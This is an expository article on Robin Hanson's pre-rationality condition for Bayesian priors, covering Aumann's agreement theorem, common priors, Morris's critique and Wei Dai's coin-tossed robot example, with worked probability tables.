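# Pre-rationality: whether an agent can approve or reject its own prior

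## What a prior is, and why its origin raises a question

Pre-rationality is a proposed standard for an agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with before any evidence arrives. On the Bayesian account of rationality, which is common in economics, statistics and philosophy, an agent holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The laws of probability leave it largely open which prior the agent should start with. The economist Robin Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, proposed the further constraint that a prior must fit the agent's own beliefs about how it came to have that prior. Whether rationality requires this is still in dispute, as is the larger question of whether an agent has any standpoint from which to approve or reject the prior it already has.

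Suppose a drunk programmer builds an AI whose prior includes an "optimism" setting, which runs from −100, where the AI expects catastrophe everywhere, to +100, where it expects paradise. The programmer hits the number pad without looking and sets it to +70. The AI learns well, so its predictions are accurate wherever it has plenty of observations, but where it has few, the setting still makes its expectations more optimistic. The AI then learns exactly how the number was chosen. What should it now think about the things it has not observed?

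The AI has to use its existing beliefs, which include the +70, to judge whether it should discount its optimism, as most people first think it should. According to those beliefs, the world probably is a pleasant place, and the programmer may simply have ended up near the right answer.

### Degrees of belief and how they change

The probabilities in this debate are degrees of belief, which are facts about an agent and need not match any fact about the world. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a coin lands heads 30% of the time, but Mary thinks it is fair, so her probability for heads is 0.5 even though the chance is 0.3. The 0.5 describes Mary, much as +70 describes the AI. An agent's belief state is the whole set of probabilities it holds at one moment.

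A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before taking a given body of evidence into account, and a posterior is what it holds afterwards. The standard rule for getting from one to the other is conditioning. On learning E, the agent drops every possibility that E rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Its new probability for any claim A is then its old probability for A given E:

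$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}$$

Learning E scales the probabilities of all the surviving possibilities by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. If the agent thought one of them twice as likely as another before learning E, it still does.

A prior is therefore relative to the evidence being considered, so yesterday's posterior can serve as the prior for today's evidence. As Econlib (2005) points out, explaining every prior this way only pushes the problem back to the first prior, and a mistake there can carry through to everything that follows. The drunk programmer's AI has a first prior, which came from the programmer.

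The least controversial flaw a prior can have is incoherence, meaning that it breaks the laws of probability. Suppose an agent gives a claim probability 0.75 and its negation 0.30, the numbers used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. The agent will think it fair to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. If it buys both, it pays $105 for a certain $100. A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent but together a sure loss, is called a Dutch book.

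The AI's optimism is not a fault of this kind, because a prior set at +70 can obey every law of probability, as can one set at −70. Coherence and conditioning do not even guarantee that an agent learns from experience in the usual direction. After an agent sees a hundred ravens, all of them black, some coherent priors make it more confident that the next raven will be black, and others make it less confident. Philosophers call the search for norms beyond coherence the problem of the priors.

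### The same evidence from two starting points

To see what a difference in priors does, suppose one copy of the AI has a mildly optimistic setting and another has a mildly pessimistic one. The optimist starts with a probability of 0.6 for the hypothesis H that a new bridge will last a century, and the pessimist starts with 0.4. Both then see the same test result, E. They agree that E had a 60% chance of occurring if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false, so E is three times as likely under H.

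| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of H | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability of H and E | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 |
| Probability of E without H | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
| Posterior probability of H | 0.36 / 0.44 ≈ 0.82 | 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67 |

Both became more confident, and the gap between them narrowed from 0.20 to about 0.15. The copies had the same evidence, made no arithmetic mistakes, and agreed on how strongly the test bore on the bridge. Only their priors for H can explain why one now assigns H a probability of 0.82 and the other 0.67.

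In terms of odds, the optimist began at 3 to 2 in favour of H and the pessimist at 2 to 3, so the optimist's odds were 2.25 times the pessimist's. After the evidence, their odds are 9 to 2 and 2 to 1, and the factor is still 2.25. Conditioning on shared evidence of agreed strength multiplies both sets of odds by the same number, so it can never remove that factor. But enough evidence can make the factor unimportant. After five independent results of the same strength, both copies give H a probability above 0.99. The optimism setting therefore matters mostly for questions on which evidence is scarce and likely to remain so.

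### Common knowledge and Aumann's theorem

In the bridge example, both agents had the same information. People who disagree usually have different information, but a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann shows that this difference is often not enough to explain their disagreement. Stating the theorem requires two more terms.

Economists describe an agent's information with a partition. They list the possible states of the world, each of which settles every question of interest, and divide the list into non-overlapping cells. The agent learns only which cell contains the true state. Hanson explains in a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, that in this model an agent's prior stays fixed and its beliefs change only when its information changes.

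A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student privately knows that the instructor will be late, but each might think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it out loud, everyone knows that everyone knows it.

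In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. The two people may have based their posteriors on quite different information, and neither has to reveal it.

Common knowledge is a strong condition. Aumann gave a small example to show that two agents, here called Alice and Bob, can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. There are four equally likely states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Alice can tell only whether the state is one of *a* and *b* or one of *c* and *d*. Bob can tell only whether it is *d*. The event in question is "*a* or *d*", and the true state is *a*. Alice knows the state is *a* or *b*, so she gives the event probability 1/2. Bob knows it is *a*, *b* or *c*, so he gives it 1/3. Alice can work out Bob's posterior because it would be 1/3 in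 both states she considers possible. Bob can work out Alice's because it would be 1/2 in every state.

Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his number. As far as he knows, the state could be *c*, and in *c* Alice could not have ruled out *d*, where his number would have been 1. If he now says "one third" aloud, both can rule out *d*. Alice stays at 1/2, but in state *c* she would have dropped to zero, so when she says "one half", Bob can rule out *c* as well. He then moves to 1/2, and they agree.

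In Aumann's other illustration, two people begin by thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each makes one private toss. The one who sees heads gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the one who sees tails gives it 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both settle on 1/2. Now suppose neither knows how many tosses the other had. One has seen three heads and a tail, the other a head and three tails, and their posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3. Each may trust their own tosses more, since the other's number could come from a single toss, and one exchange may not bring them to agreement. But they share a prior over how many tosses each would get, so every new number is further evidence about what the other saw, and Aumann's result implies that the exchange continues until their numbers match.

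### Why the theorem needs a common prior

In both illustrations, a posterior signals the evidence behind it. Bob can infer Alice's evidence from her posterior because he knows her prior, which is the same as his. Without a common prior, the theorem fails. The optimist and the pessimist know each other's priors and know that they saw the same test, so the pessimist's posterior of 0.67 gives the optimist no new information. Their posteriors are common knowledge but remain unequal however long they discuss the bridge.

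The common prior assumption excludes such pairs. It holds that rational agents share one prior, so all their differences in belief come from differences in information. Aumann took the case for it from another game theorist, John Harsanyi, who had argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann allowed that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. But he did not think this evidence conclusive, because such people may also suspect each other of systematic bias in how they handle information.

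Harsanyi's claim is a weak argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common knowledge reports the obvious objection that "all differences must come from information" merely restates the common prior assumption and gives no independent reason to accept it. That seems right, because someone who thinks 0.6 and 0.4 are both reasonable prior probabilities will not change their mind on hearing that reasonable people have the same prior.

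Later work has weakened the premise without removing this difficulty. In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) derive a version of the theorem without information partitions or a single prior that the agents share over all states. They replace the common prior with a condition they call local consistency, which requires the two agents to hold the same probabilities if they have the same information but otherwise lets their probabilities differ. This condition still excludes the two AIs at the bridge, which have the same information but different probabilities.

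If two competent Bayesians still disagree after a full and honest exchange, the cause is their priors, and the disagreement is reasonable only if both priors are. An obvious way to judge the priors is to look at where they came from. This applies to people as well as machines. If there were a gene for optimism, Hanson notes, you might believe that you had an even chance of getting your mother's optimism or your father's pessimism, and that your sister faced a separate draw with the same odds. An agent in the usual model can't reason this way, because every agent is certain of everyone's prior in every state, so there are no probabilities for having received a different one.

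### Two questions and four views

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski's commentary on Hanson's paper, and the discussion that follows it contain two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether an agent can judge its own prior to be bad, and what it must believe about the process that produced that prior. The second is whether a realistic agent has a prior at all. The drunk programmer's AI has one by stipulation, because somebody typed it in. Nobody wrote down a person's prior in this way, and a reasoner that is still working out what follows from its own beliefs may never have held one complete set of probabilities. The questions are related because an agent with no identifiable prior can hardly judge it, though it can still ask whether its present beliefs came from an unreliable process.

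There are four competing views on these questions. Hanson holds that a prior must fit the agent's beliefs about its origin, so the AI cannot consistently keep its +70 while believing that the number pad had nothing to do with how pleasant the world is. Subjective Bayesians hold that coherence is enough, so +70 is as permissible as any other coherent starting point, and the AI should condition on the programmer's drunkenness as it would on any other fact. Objective Bayesians hold that rationality further restricts the starting point. They typically require the agent to spread its probability evenly over certain possibilities unless it has some reason not to, so an unsupported +70 would be a mistake even if a sober programmer had chosen it with care. Demski raises the possibility that no belief state need be *the* prior. On this view, an agent has a sequence of belief states, some of them prior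 relative to others, and it may become rational over time without ever having had a perfectly rational starting point.

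## The view that a prior must fit beliefs about its origin

Hanson's argument starts from a common reaction to learning where a belief came from. Suppose you learn that experimenters physically adjusted your brain to give you your firm belief that fleas sing. Hanson, who takes the example from William Talbott, thinks you might well find it irrational to go on believing it. He suggests that being more optimistic than your sister because of a genetic lottery might be irrational in the same way.

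The two cases differ slightly, because the experimenters replaced a belief you already had, while the lottery gave you your starting point. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, doubt that this matters. Someone who finds that a memory error has suddenly changed a long-held belief would probably want to fix it, and they ask why that person should be more accepting of the random processes that produced their earliest beliefs. One possible answer is that the person with the memory error has older beliefs to go back to, while a newborn has none. Hanson's formal model deals with this by giving every agent a set of hypothetical older beliefs.

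### Why the standard model leaves no room for the question

An agent in the standard model has no probabilities for having received a different prior. The model has a finite set Ω of states, one prior *pᵢ* for each agent *i*, and an information partition for each agent at each time. The modeller lists the priors once for the whole model, so the list is the same in every state and is common knowledge.

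This holds even when the priors differ. Cowen and Hanson point out that agents with different priors must fully anticipate their disagreements, since each knows exactly what the other would estimate given the same information.

An agent that knows its own prior can't use that prior to work out what it should believe if it had a different one. It gives zero probability to having any other prior, so conditioning on one would require dividing by zero. Demski makes this point in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* and wonders what would happen without the assumption that agents know their own priors. Hanson keeps the assumption and builds a larger model around it.

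### Pre-agents and pre-priors

In the larger model, a possibility is a pair (*ω*, *p*), which Hanson calls a pre-state. Here *ω* is an ordinary state, and *p* = (*p₁*, …, *p_N*) lists the priors that the *N* agents receive. For example, with two ordinary states and two agents who could each receive either of two priors, there are 2 × 4 = 8 pre-states. Fixing *p* gives a standard model, so the larger model is a collection of standard models that differ only in the agents' priors.

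Inside each of those models, the agents still know everyone's prior. Hanson therefore introduces a pre-agent for each agent, to represent what the agent would believe before it knew which priors nature would assign. The pre-agent's probabilities over the pre-states are its pre-prior, *qᵢ*. Whenever the agent and its pre-agent both have beliefs, they have the same information. Hanson allows different agents to have different pre-priors.

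The pre-rationality condition links the pre-prior to the prior. For every ordinary event *E*,

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N) = p_i(E)$$

The left side gives the probabilities of pre-agent *i* after it conditions on the fact that nature gave the agents these priors, and the right side is agent *i*'s own prior. The two must match, as if the agent had acquired its prior by learning who got which prior. This must hold for every list of priors that the pre-agent thinks possible, including lists on which agent *i* gets a prior it does not actually have, and most of what the condition requires comes from those other lists.

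### Two theorems and two corollaries

All of Hanson's results follow from this equation in a line or two. The left side contains all *N* priors, but the right side depends only on agent *i*'s, so changing anyone else's prior while holding *pᵢ* fixed can't change the left side. This gives Theorem 1, which says that in the pre-prior *qᵢ*, given agent *i*'s own prior, every event is independent of the other agents' priors. Once pre-agent *i* knows which prior agent *i* got, learning the others' priors gives it no further information about the world.

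Now suppose pre-agent *i* learns only agent *i*'s prior. Its probability for *E* is then an average over all the priors the others might have, which we can write as *p₋ᵢ*, weighted by how likely each combination is. But every term in that average is *pᵢ*(*E*), so the average is too:

$$q_i(E \mid p_i) = \sum_{p_{-i}} q_i(p_{-i} \mid p_i)\, p_i(E) = p_i(E)$$

This is Theorem 2, and it implies that an agent's own prior is evidence. If the pre-agent learns that its agent received a prior giving *E* a probability of 0.6, the pre-agent changes its own probability for *E* to 0.6.

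The first corollary compares two priors, *P* and *P′*, that the same agent might have received. If the pre-agent thinks *E* is equally likely whichever prior the agent receives, then *P*(*E*) = *P′*(*E*), because by Theorem 2 these are the pre-agent's probabilities for *E* given each prior. So if *P* and *P′* differ about *E*, the pre-agent must think *E* is more likely when the agent receives the prior that assigns it the higher probability. Hanson describes such a prior as one that would "track truth".

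The second corollary is about exchanging priors. Suppose agent *i* has prior *P* and agent *j* has prior *P′*, and compare this with the case in which each had received the other's prior. Pre-agent *i* assigns *E* probability *P*(*E*) in the actual case and *P′*(*E*) in the exchanged one. If it thinks *E* is equally likely in both cases, the two priors must agree about *E*. By Bayes' rule, they must also agree about *E* if pre-agent *i* thinks the two assignments of priors are equally likely given that *E* is true, and equally likely given that *E* is false.

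### Two copies and a bridge

The two copies of the AI from the earlier bridge example illustrate this. Let *E* now be the claim that the bridge will last a century, and suppose the settings could have come out in only two ways. In assignment X, copy 1 gets the optimistic prior, which gives *E* a probability of 0.6, and copy 2 gets the pessimistic one, which gives it 0.4. In assignment Y, the priors are swapped. Both pre-agents think X and Y are equally likely.

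The condition requires copy 1 to hold *q₁*(*E* | X) = 0.6 and *q₁*(*E* | Y) = 0.4. Copy 2 is the pessimist in X and the optimist in Y, so it must hold *q₂*(*E* | X) = 0.4 and *q₂*(*E* | Y) = 0.6. Multiplying each of these probabilities by one half gives the two pre-priors in full.

| | Copy 1's pre-prior | Copy 2's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|
| X, and the bridge lasts | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| X, and it does not | 0.20 | 0.30 |
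| Y, and the bridge lasts | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Y, and it does not | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Both columns give the bridge an even chance of lasting and X an even chance of being true. The copies disagree only about how the two are correlated. If the bridge is going to last, X has a probability of 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 under copy 1's pre-prior and 0.4 under copy 2's. Each copy thinks that a durable bridge raised its own chance of being the optimist. This is an origin dispute, a disagreement between agents about how their priors were produced.

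Suppose copy 1's pre-agent instead believes that the assignment had nothing to do with the bridge, as most people would if a programmer made it by hitting a number pad. Then *q₁*(*E* | X) and *q₁*(*E* | Y) are equal. The condition requires their shared value to be both 0.6 and 0.4, so it excludes this pre-prior. Copy 1 could believe that the assignment was independent of the bridge only if the optimistic and pessimistic priors gave *E* the same probability.

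Letting the settings vary separately illustrates Theorem 1. Suppose each copy is equally likely to get either setting, and copy 1's pre-agent learns only that copy 2 got the optimistic one. If the two draws are independent, this tells the pre-agent nothing about copy 1's setting, and its probability for *E* stays at 0.5. If the settings match 80% of the time, perhaps because one programmer chose both, the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Copy 2's setting is evidence about the bridge only because it is evidence about copy 1's setting, so once the pre-agent knows copy 1's setting, learning copy 2's doesn't change its probability for *E*.

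### "My prior had special origins"

In *Rationality Requires Common Priors* (2018), Hanson sums up the result as the belief that "my prior had special origins". An agent whose prior differs from other people's must believe that the process that produced its own prior connected that prior to the facts, and that other people's priors are connected to the facts only through their resemblance to its own.

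Hanson's main example is a pair of astronomers who know the same cosmological data and both try to be Bayesians. One thinks the universe is probably open and infinite, and the other thinks it is probably closed and finite. They attribute the difference to their priors. On Hanson's condition, neither can believe that their priors were just as likely to have been switched whatever the size of the universe. The astronomer who favours a finite universe has to believe that he was more likely to end up with such a prior if the universe is finite, and that his colleague's prior does not depend on the size of the universe in this way. It is very hard to see how the size of the universe could have affected one astronomer's early dispositions in this way, let alone his and not his colleague's.

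The example of the optimism gene works the same way, except that we know more about the mechanism. Mendelian inheritance is random and treats siblings alike. You would not be more likely to inherit the optimistic gene in a world where optimism was more appropriate, and your gene would be no better matched to the facts than your sister's. Anyone who accepts this believes in the kind of independence that the bridge example excluded, so they violate pre-rationality if they let their prior depend on which gene they got. Hanson cites a twin study for the claim that genes influence general attitudes, notes that others dispute it, and argues only about what would follow if it were true.

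He extends the point to culture. If children get their priors by copying the adults they see, standard theories give little reason to think that some children are better at picking adults whose outlook fits the facts. Some children may learn more from what they see, but that difference in information belongs in their information partitions and can't justify different priors.

An agent could accept the conclusion and believe that it is special. This would be odd, because the pre-priors in the table for the two copies are mirror images, and each favours whichever copy holds it. Cowen and Hanson describe a similar pair, John and Mary. John believes, without any evidence, that he reasons better than Mary, and also that if he had been Mary, he would have believed that Mary reasons better. Mary's beliefs are the same in reverse. Cowen and Hanson object that if you know enough about John and Mary's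 experience, intelligence and education, learning which one is *you* should not help you predict which of them is right. They call this requirement indexical independence. One could accept either this requirement or pre-rationality without the other. But a pre-rational agent that disagrees with others because of its prior is very likely to violate indexical independence, unless it can point to some feature of its own history that explains why its prior, and not the others', followed the facts.

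### Knowing about genes before having beliefs

People learn about Mendel's rules during their lives, but a pre-agent represents an agent before it has learned anything, so it is unclear how a pre-agent could know how genes work.

Hanson's answer is to condition both sides on background information *B*, the information on which we base our beliefs about where priors come from:

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N, B) = p_i(E \mid B)$$

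The new condition follows from the original one without any new assumption. The original condition applies both to the event "*E* and *B*" and to *B* alone, and dividing the first equation by the second gives the new one. Both theorems and both corollaries then hold given *B*. Someone who accepts Mendel's rules can include them in *B* and consider the probability of *E* under their prior, given those rules.

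The generalised condition allows priors to differ for agents who are unsure of *B*, the claim that the programmer chose the settings blindly. Suppose both of the AI's possible priors give *B* a probability of one half. Given *B*, both priors give the bridge a 0.5 chance of lasting. If *B* is false, the optimistic prior gives it 0.7 and the pessimistic prior gives it 0.3. The optimist therefore starts at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6 and the pessimist at 0.4, as before. When they learn that the programmer was drunk and chose blindly, both move to 0.5 and no longer disagree. The AI from the original story, however, still expects a pleasant world after learning about the number pad, so it cannot meet the condition while believing that the choice was unrelated to what the world is like.

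Demski thinks *B* is essential, and reads the condition as plausible only given some knowledge of one's origins. A person who learns how genes affect optimism should correct for that effect. They are then pre-rational, because they regard whatever still influences their beliefs as reasonable. This requirement is weaker than Hanson's equation, which has to hold from the start. Demski notes that Hanson doesn't say what kind of prior would make an agent pre-rational when it learns the appropriate *B*. In the bridge example, the priors respond correctly to the programmer's drunkenness because the example gives them the right conditional probabilities. The condition doesn't specify what an agent should do if its prior lacks them.

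His more basic worry is that no real agent has a pre-prior, so it is unclear why an agent should care about a rule that refers to one. Cowen and Hanson partly answer this when they discuss ordinary priors. Many economic models contain no time before the agents acquired their private information, so in those models an ordinary prior is also counterfactual, describing what the agents would believe if they were sufficiently ignorant. Cowen and Hanson argue that such a prior can be considered as real as anything else we use to explain people's opinions. But an ordinary prior has to yield the agent's actual beliefs when the agent conditions on its actual information, and no comparable requirement fixes the pre-prior's probabilities for priors the agent never had. The agent's opinion about how its prior came about can fix them. For siblings, that opinion is a well-tested theory of inheritance,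 and the pre-prior seems no more mysterious than any other answer to a "what if" question. It is much less clear what someone's pre-prior would be if they had no idea where their outlook came from.

### Does the condition lead to common priors?

The condition rules out certain combinations of a prior and beliefs about its origin, but by itself it rules out no prior. Whatever priors the agents have, setting *qᵢ*(*E* | *p*) equal to *pᵢ*(*E*) for every list *p* gives a pre-prior that satisfies the condition. An astronomer who believes that the universe arranged for his prior to match its size can be pre-rational. An agent that is certain it could never have had any other prior can also be pre-rational, however foolish that prior is, because there is then no other list to compare.

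The step to common priors therefore needs the empirical premise that nature treated people symmetrically and that the processes that gave them their priors had nothing to do with what they are arguing about. In the bridge example, both pre-agents thought an exchange of priors exactly as likely as the actual assignment, yet priors of 0.6 and 0.4 satisfied the condition. To rule out such differences, they must also think an exchange equally likely *given* that the bridge will last, and equally likely given that it will not. Cowen and Hanson omit this qualification when they write informally that if Mary thinks nature was just as likely to have switched her prior with John's, the two priors should be the same. Taken literally, this is false, as the table above shows. Hanson's 2006 corollary includes the qualification. Cowen and Hanson also say, correctly, that priors about an event should be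 the same if John and Mary think the chance of getting each prior was independent of that event.

Agents also can't justify different priors by agreeing that one of them had a better origin. Suppose both copies know that a careful team set copy 1's optimism and a drunk programmer set copy 2's. If they also agree about how the possible settings relate to the facts, they have the same *q*(*E* | *p*), and the condition requires both priors to equal it. Copy 2 can't admit that copy 1's prior is better and still keep its own. The copies can have different priors only if they disagree about the origins, which gives Hanson's paper its title, "Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes".

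For siblings who differ by one gene, the empirical premise is about as good as such premises get. For people in general, Hanson relies on two observations. The first is that people mostly accept that nature treated individuals symmetrically in advance, even though they disagree about where humankind came from. The second is that most of the things people argue about have no bearing on how priors arise. The second observation fails for some important disputes. Suppose two people disagree about whether there is a god who gives believers sound instincts. The believer thinks that if the god exists, believers' priors are more likely to be right, so their dispute is also about the origin of their priors. Hanson's argument has much less force against the believer than against the astronomers.

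In the 2018 essay, Hanson calls common priors the "obvious and easy way" to avoid thinking your own prior special. They do keep you from thinking it special compared with other people's. But the first corollary compares an agent's prior with the prior that the same agent might have had, so it applies just as well when everyone shares a prior.

Suppose all humans start with a probability of 0.6 for some claim *E*, but would all have started with 0.4 if their ancestors had lived somewhere harsher. Even though they all agree, the condition requires *E* to have a probability of 0.6 given the actual history and 0.4 given the harsher one. That may be reasonable if *E* is about how often harvests fail, since pessimism about harvests is more appropriate in a harsh place, but it is not reasonable if *E* is about the size of the universe. Two astronomers who share a prior in favour of an infinite universe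 have no dispute over priors, but each must still believe that their shared prior would have been different only if the chances of an infinite universe were different.

Hanson says only that letting your prior depend on the average attitudes of your species "may not" violate pre-rationality. In the discussion of Demski's commentary, one participant argued that the species average is a good guide only where evolution favoured correct beliefs, and that selection for correct beliefs is probably weak on topics that are hard to test. Another replied that without such selection, you have little reason to trust your own beliefs on the topic either. Both points seem right, and together they count against Hanson's suggestion. If nothing connected human priors to the size of the universe, sharing a prior does not create the connection. The argument is therefore considerably stronger against individual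 quirks than for the prior humans would share without them.

### Morris's case against common priors

Economists had argued about common priors for some time before Hanson's paper. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, discusses an oddity in how they use the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each decision maker. Economists readily accepted that utilities are personal, so one person can like apples more than another does. But in practice they have been unwilling to treat probabilities the same way, and almost always assume that everyone has the same prior.

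*A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) reports Morris's argument that it makes little sense to allow for individual beliefs and then impose the common prior assumption, which makes them equal. The paper also shows that the foundations of Bayesian theory give the assumption little support. Savage explicitly allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence could have different degrees of confidence in the same claim. Even Aumann, who later defended common priors against the economist Faruk Gul, wrote that the assumption "is not a tautological consequence of the Bayesian approach."

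In the 2018 essay, Hanson rejects an argument for common priors that starts from the fact that choices depend only on probabilities multiplied by utilities. Any prior can therefore describe someone's choices if their utilities are adjusted to compensate, and proponents could conclude that we may as well use the same prior for everyone. Hanson answers that this adjustment supports different priors just as well. He also thinks it misdescribes people, since believing that a flood is unlikely is different from not caring much about floods.

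Morris also discusses an objection that Aumann had already considered, that apparently rational people openly disagree all the time. On this argument, a model with common priors is bound to miss important features of the world. This is a good argument against using common priors to describe people, but a weaker one about what rationality requires, because people may be failing to meet that standard. Hanson begins from the same observation, that people can often predict which way someone else will go on disagreeing with them, and leaves open whether this makes them irrational.

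Morris also proved a result that connects differing priors to betting. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) explains it in terms of type spaces, which are models that list every belief state each player might be in, including beliefs about the other players' beliefs. A finite type space has a common prior that gives every belief state positive probability if and only if it contains no acceptable bet. For example, if the two copies at the bridge bet a dollar at even odds on whether it lasts, the optimist expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = $0.20, and so does the pessimist on the other side. Both would be glad to bet, even after learning that the other was glad too.

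A bookmaker could exploit this by selling the optimist a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge lasts, and the pessimist a ticket that pays $1 if it does not, each for 59 cents. The bookmaker collects $1.18 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Cowen and Hanson note that a group can avoid sure losses like this only if all its members offer the same odds. But this isn't a Dutch book against either copy, because each expects to make a cent and could come out ahead. The usual argument for coherence relies on a loss that the agent itself is certain to suffer. The group version supports common priors only if each copy cares about the pair's combined loss, and ordinary Bayesian rationality doesn't require that.

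Hellman and Pintér extend Morris's result to infinite type spaces and conclude that the idea of a "real" common prior is not always meaningful. Hanson's model is finite, so their result does not affect his derivation. But if no finite list could cover all the beliefs people might have, their result makes it less clear what his conclusion would mean for people.

Many economists who assume common priors don't claim that rationality requires them. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) report that the most common justification is the practical one that differences in priors stop mattering after enough shared experience. They examine this claim with a model in which two people with different priors see the same infinite sequence of signals, and note that the existing results cover people who are certain how to interpret the signals. This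 restriction is substantial because people can also have different priors about what a signal means. The justification also doesn't help with questions such as the astronomers', where people still disagree after sharing their evidence.

Some also keep the assumption because they fear that without it a model could predict anything. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* cites Morris as an inspiration for showing that this fear is mistaken and that models with different priors can give substantive results. Morris also suggested a reason for priors to differ. Some games have several equilibria, or stable patterns of play, and each comes with different expectations about what the players will do. Cowen and Hanson reply that the players still agree on the prior within any one equilibrium, which seems to answer that argument.

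### What Hanson adds

The opposite extreme from common priors is the view that priors are like tastes, with none more rational than another. Cowen and Hanson point out that this view would make almost every belief acceptable, because evidence rarely settles a disputed question with certainty. People who think some beliefs are irrational therefore have to restrict priors somehow. Most already do, since they expect a person to keep the same prior from day to day.

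Cowen and Hanson try to extend that restriction to everyone. If my prior today should match yesterday's because yesterday's self caused today's, then the same reasoning applies at each earlier link in the chain of causes. If conception counts as a link, the chain runs back through parents to a common ancestor, so all humans should share one prior. Most people would stop at conception, with good reason. I reached today's beliefs by starting with yesterday's and conditioning on what I learned, but a child doesn't form its beliefs by starting with its parents' and conditioning on its birth.

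Hanson's 2006 argument is better than this one, and better than Harsanyi's claim that all differences in belief must come from information, because it does not start by assuming that agents agree about anything. Hanson takes a single agent with its own pre-prior and asks whether its prior is consistent with its beliefs about genes, upbringing or programmers. Someone who thinks probabilities are as personal as tastes can still be inconsistent in this way. Hanson also shows exactly which belief about origins a person must give up to keep an unusual prior, and most people hold that belief quite firmly.

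But Savage's theory doesn't imply the pre-rationality condition. Hanson adds it as a further requirement, so Morris's claim that common priors do not follow from Bayesian rationality still stands. The astronomers can keep their different priors by denying either that those priors had symmetric origins or that a prior must fit beliefs about its origin. Modern genetics makes the first denial hard to believe. The second is easier to defend than it looks, and critics argue against Hanson with the example of a robot whose programmer chose its prior by tossing a coin.

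## The view that coherence is enough

Wei Dai, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, devised the robot example in the first of two posts about Hanson's paper in November 2009. The forum's short entry on the subject, *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, lists both posts beneath the story of the drunk programmer. Dai had understood the paper several times over the years and forgotten it each time, and he thought the main difficulty was its lack of a worked example. His example has a single agent and a single future event.

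A programmer builds a robot whose prior covers only the outcome of coin A, which someone will toss after the robot wakes up. The prior can be optimistic, giving heads a probability of 0.6, or pessimistic, giving it 0.4. The programmer tosses an unrelated coin, B, to choose between them, and installs the optimistic prior if B lands heads.

Suppose B lands heads. The optimistic robot wakes up, reads Hanson's paper and asks where its prior came from, and the programmer tells it about coin B. The robot now needs a pre-prior. The natural one combines what the programmer said with what the robot already believes about coin A. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 for B and 0.6 for A. Because the coins are independent, it gives two heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

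The pre-rationality condition requires this pre-prior to match each prior the robot might have received, when conditioned on the robot having received it. Given that the programmer installed the optimistic prior, the pre-prior assigns heads on coin A a probability of 0.6, which matches. Given the pessimistic prior, it still assigns 0.6, since B has no bearing on A, and this doesn't match the pessimistic prior's 0.4.

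No other pre-prior satisfies the condition either, because independence again allows only one probability where the condition requires both 0.6 and 0.4. The robot could satisfy the condition by believing that A is more likely to land heads when B does, but the programmer insists that this is false.

Unlike the two copies at the bridge, the robot faces no actual agent who disagrees with it. It disagrees only with the robot it would have been if B had landed tails. So it can't solve the problem by adopting a prior in common with other agents, and any fault in its position must lie in how its own beliefs fit together.

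### Why the robot may keep its 0.6

By ordinary standards, the robot's beliefs fit together. Its probabilities for the four ways the coins can land are 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1. When it learns that B landed heads, it conditions, and its probability for heads on A becomes 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the same as before. The robot has treated the news about its origin as it would treat any other fact, and the fact turned out to be irrelevant to coin A. Anyone who thinks the robot should now be less confident of heads on A has to explain how coin B bears on coin A, but the example stipulates that the two are unrelated.

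It is also unclear what the robot should believe instead. 0.5 seems right to us because we know a lot about coins, but the robot doesn't, because Dai gave it a prior over nothing except coin A. It expects to gain 5 cents from a 55-cent ticket that pays $1 on heads, and at 0.5 it would turn the ticket down. As far as the robot can tell, moving to 0.5 would mean refusing good bets. The pessimistic robot would object to moving up to 0.5 for the same reason, since it would have to refuse bets on tails that it considers good.

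A more general argument also supports the robot. In the discussion under *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that justification has to stop somewhere. Nobody can trace a belief back through an infinite series of unbiased steps, so finding a bias in the process that created your prior is not, on its own, a reason to give the prior up. You also need beliefs to judge that process, and those beliefs came from somewhere too. An agent that discarded every belief it could not trace to a sound source would have none left for judging whether a source is sound.

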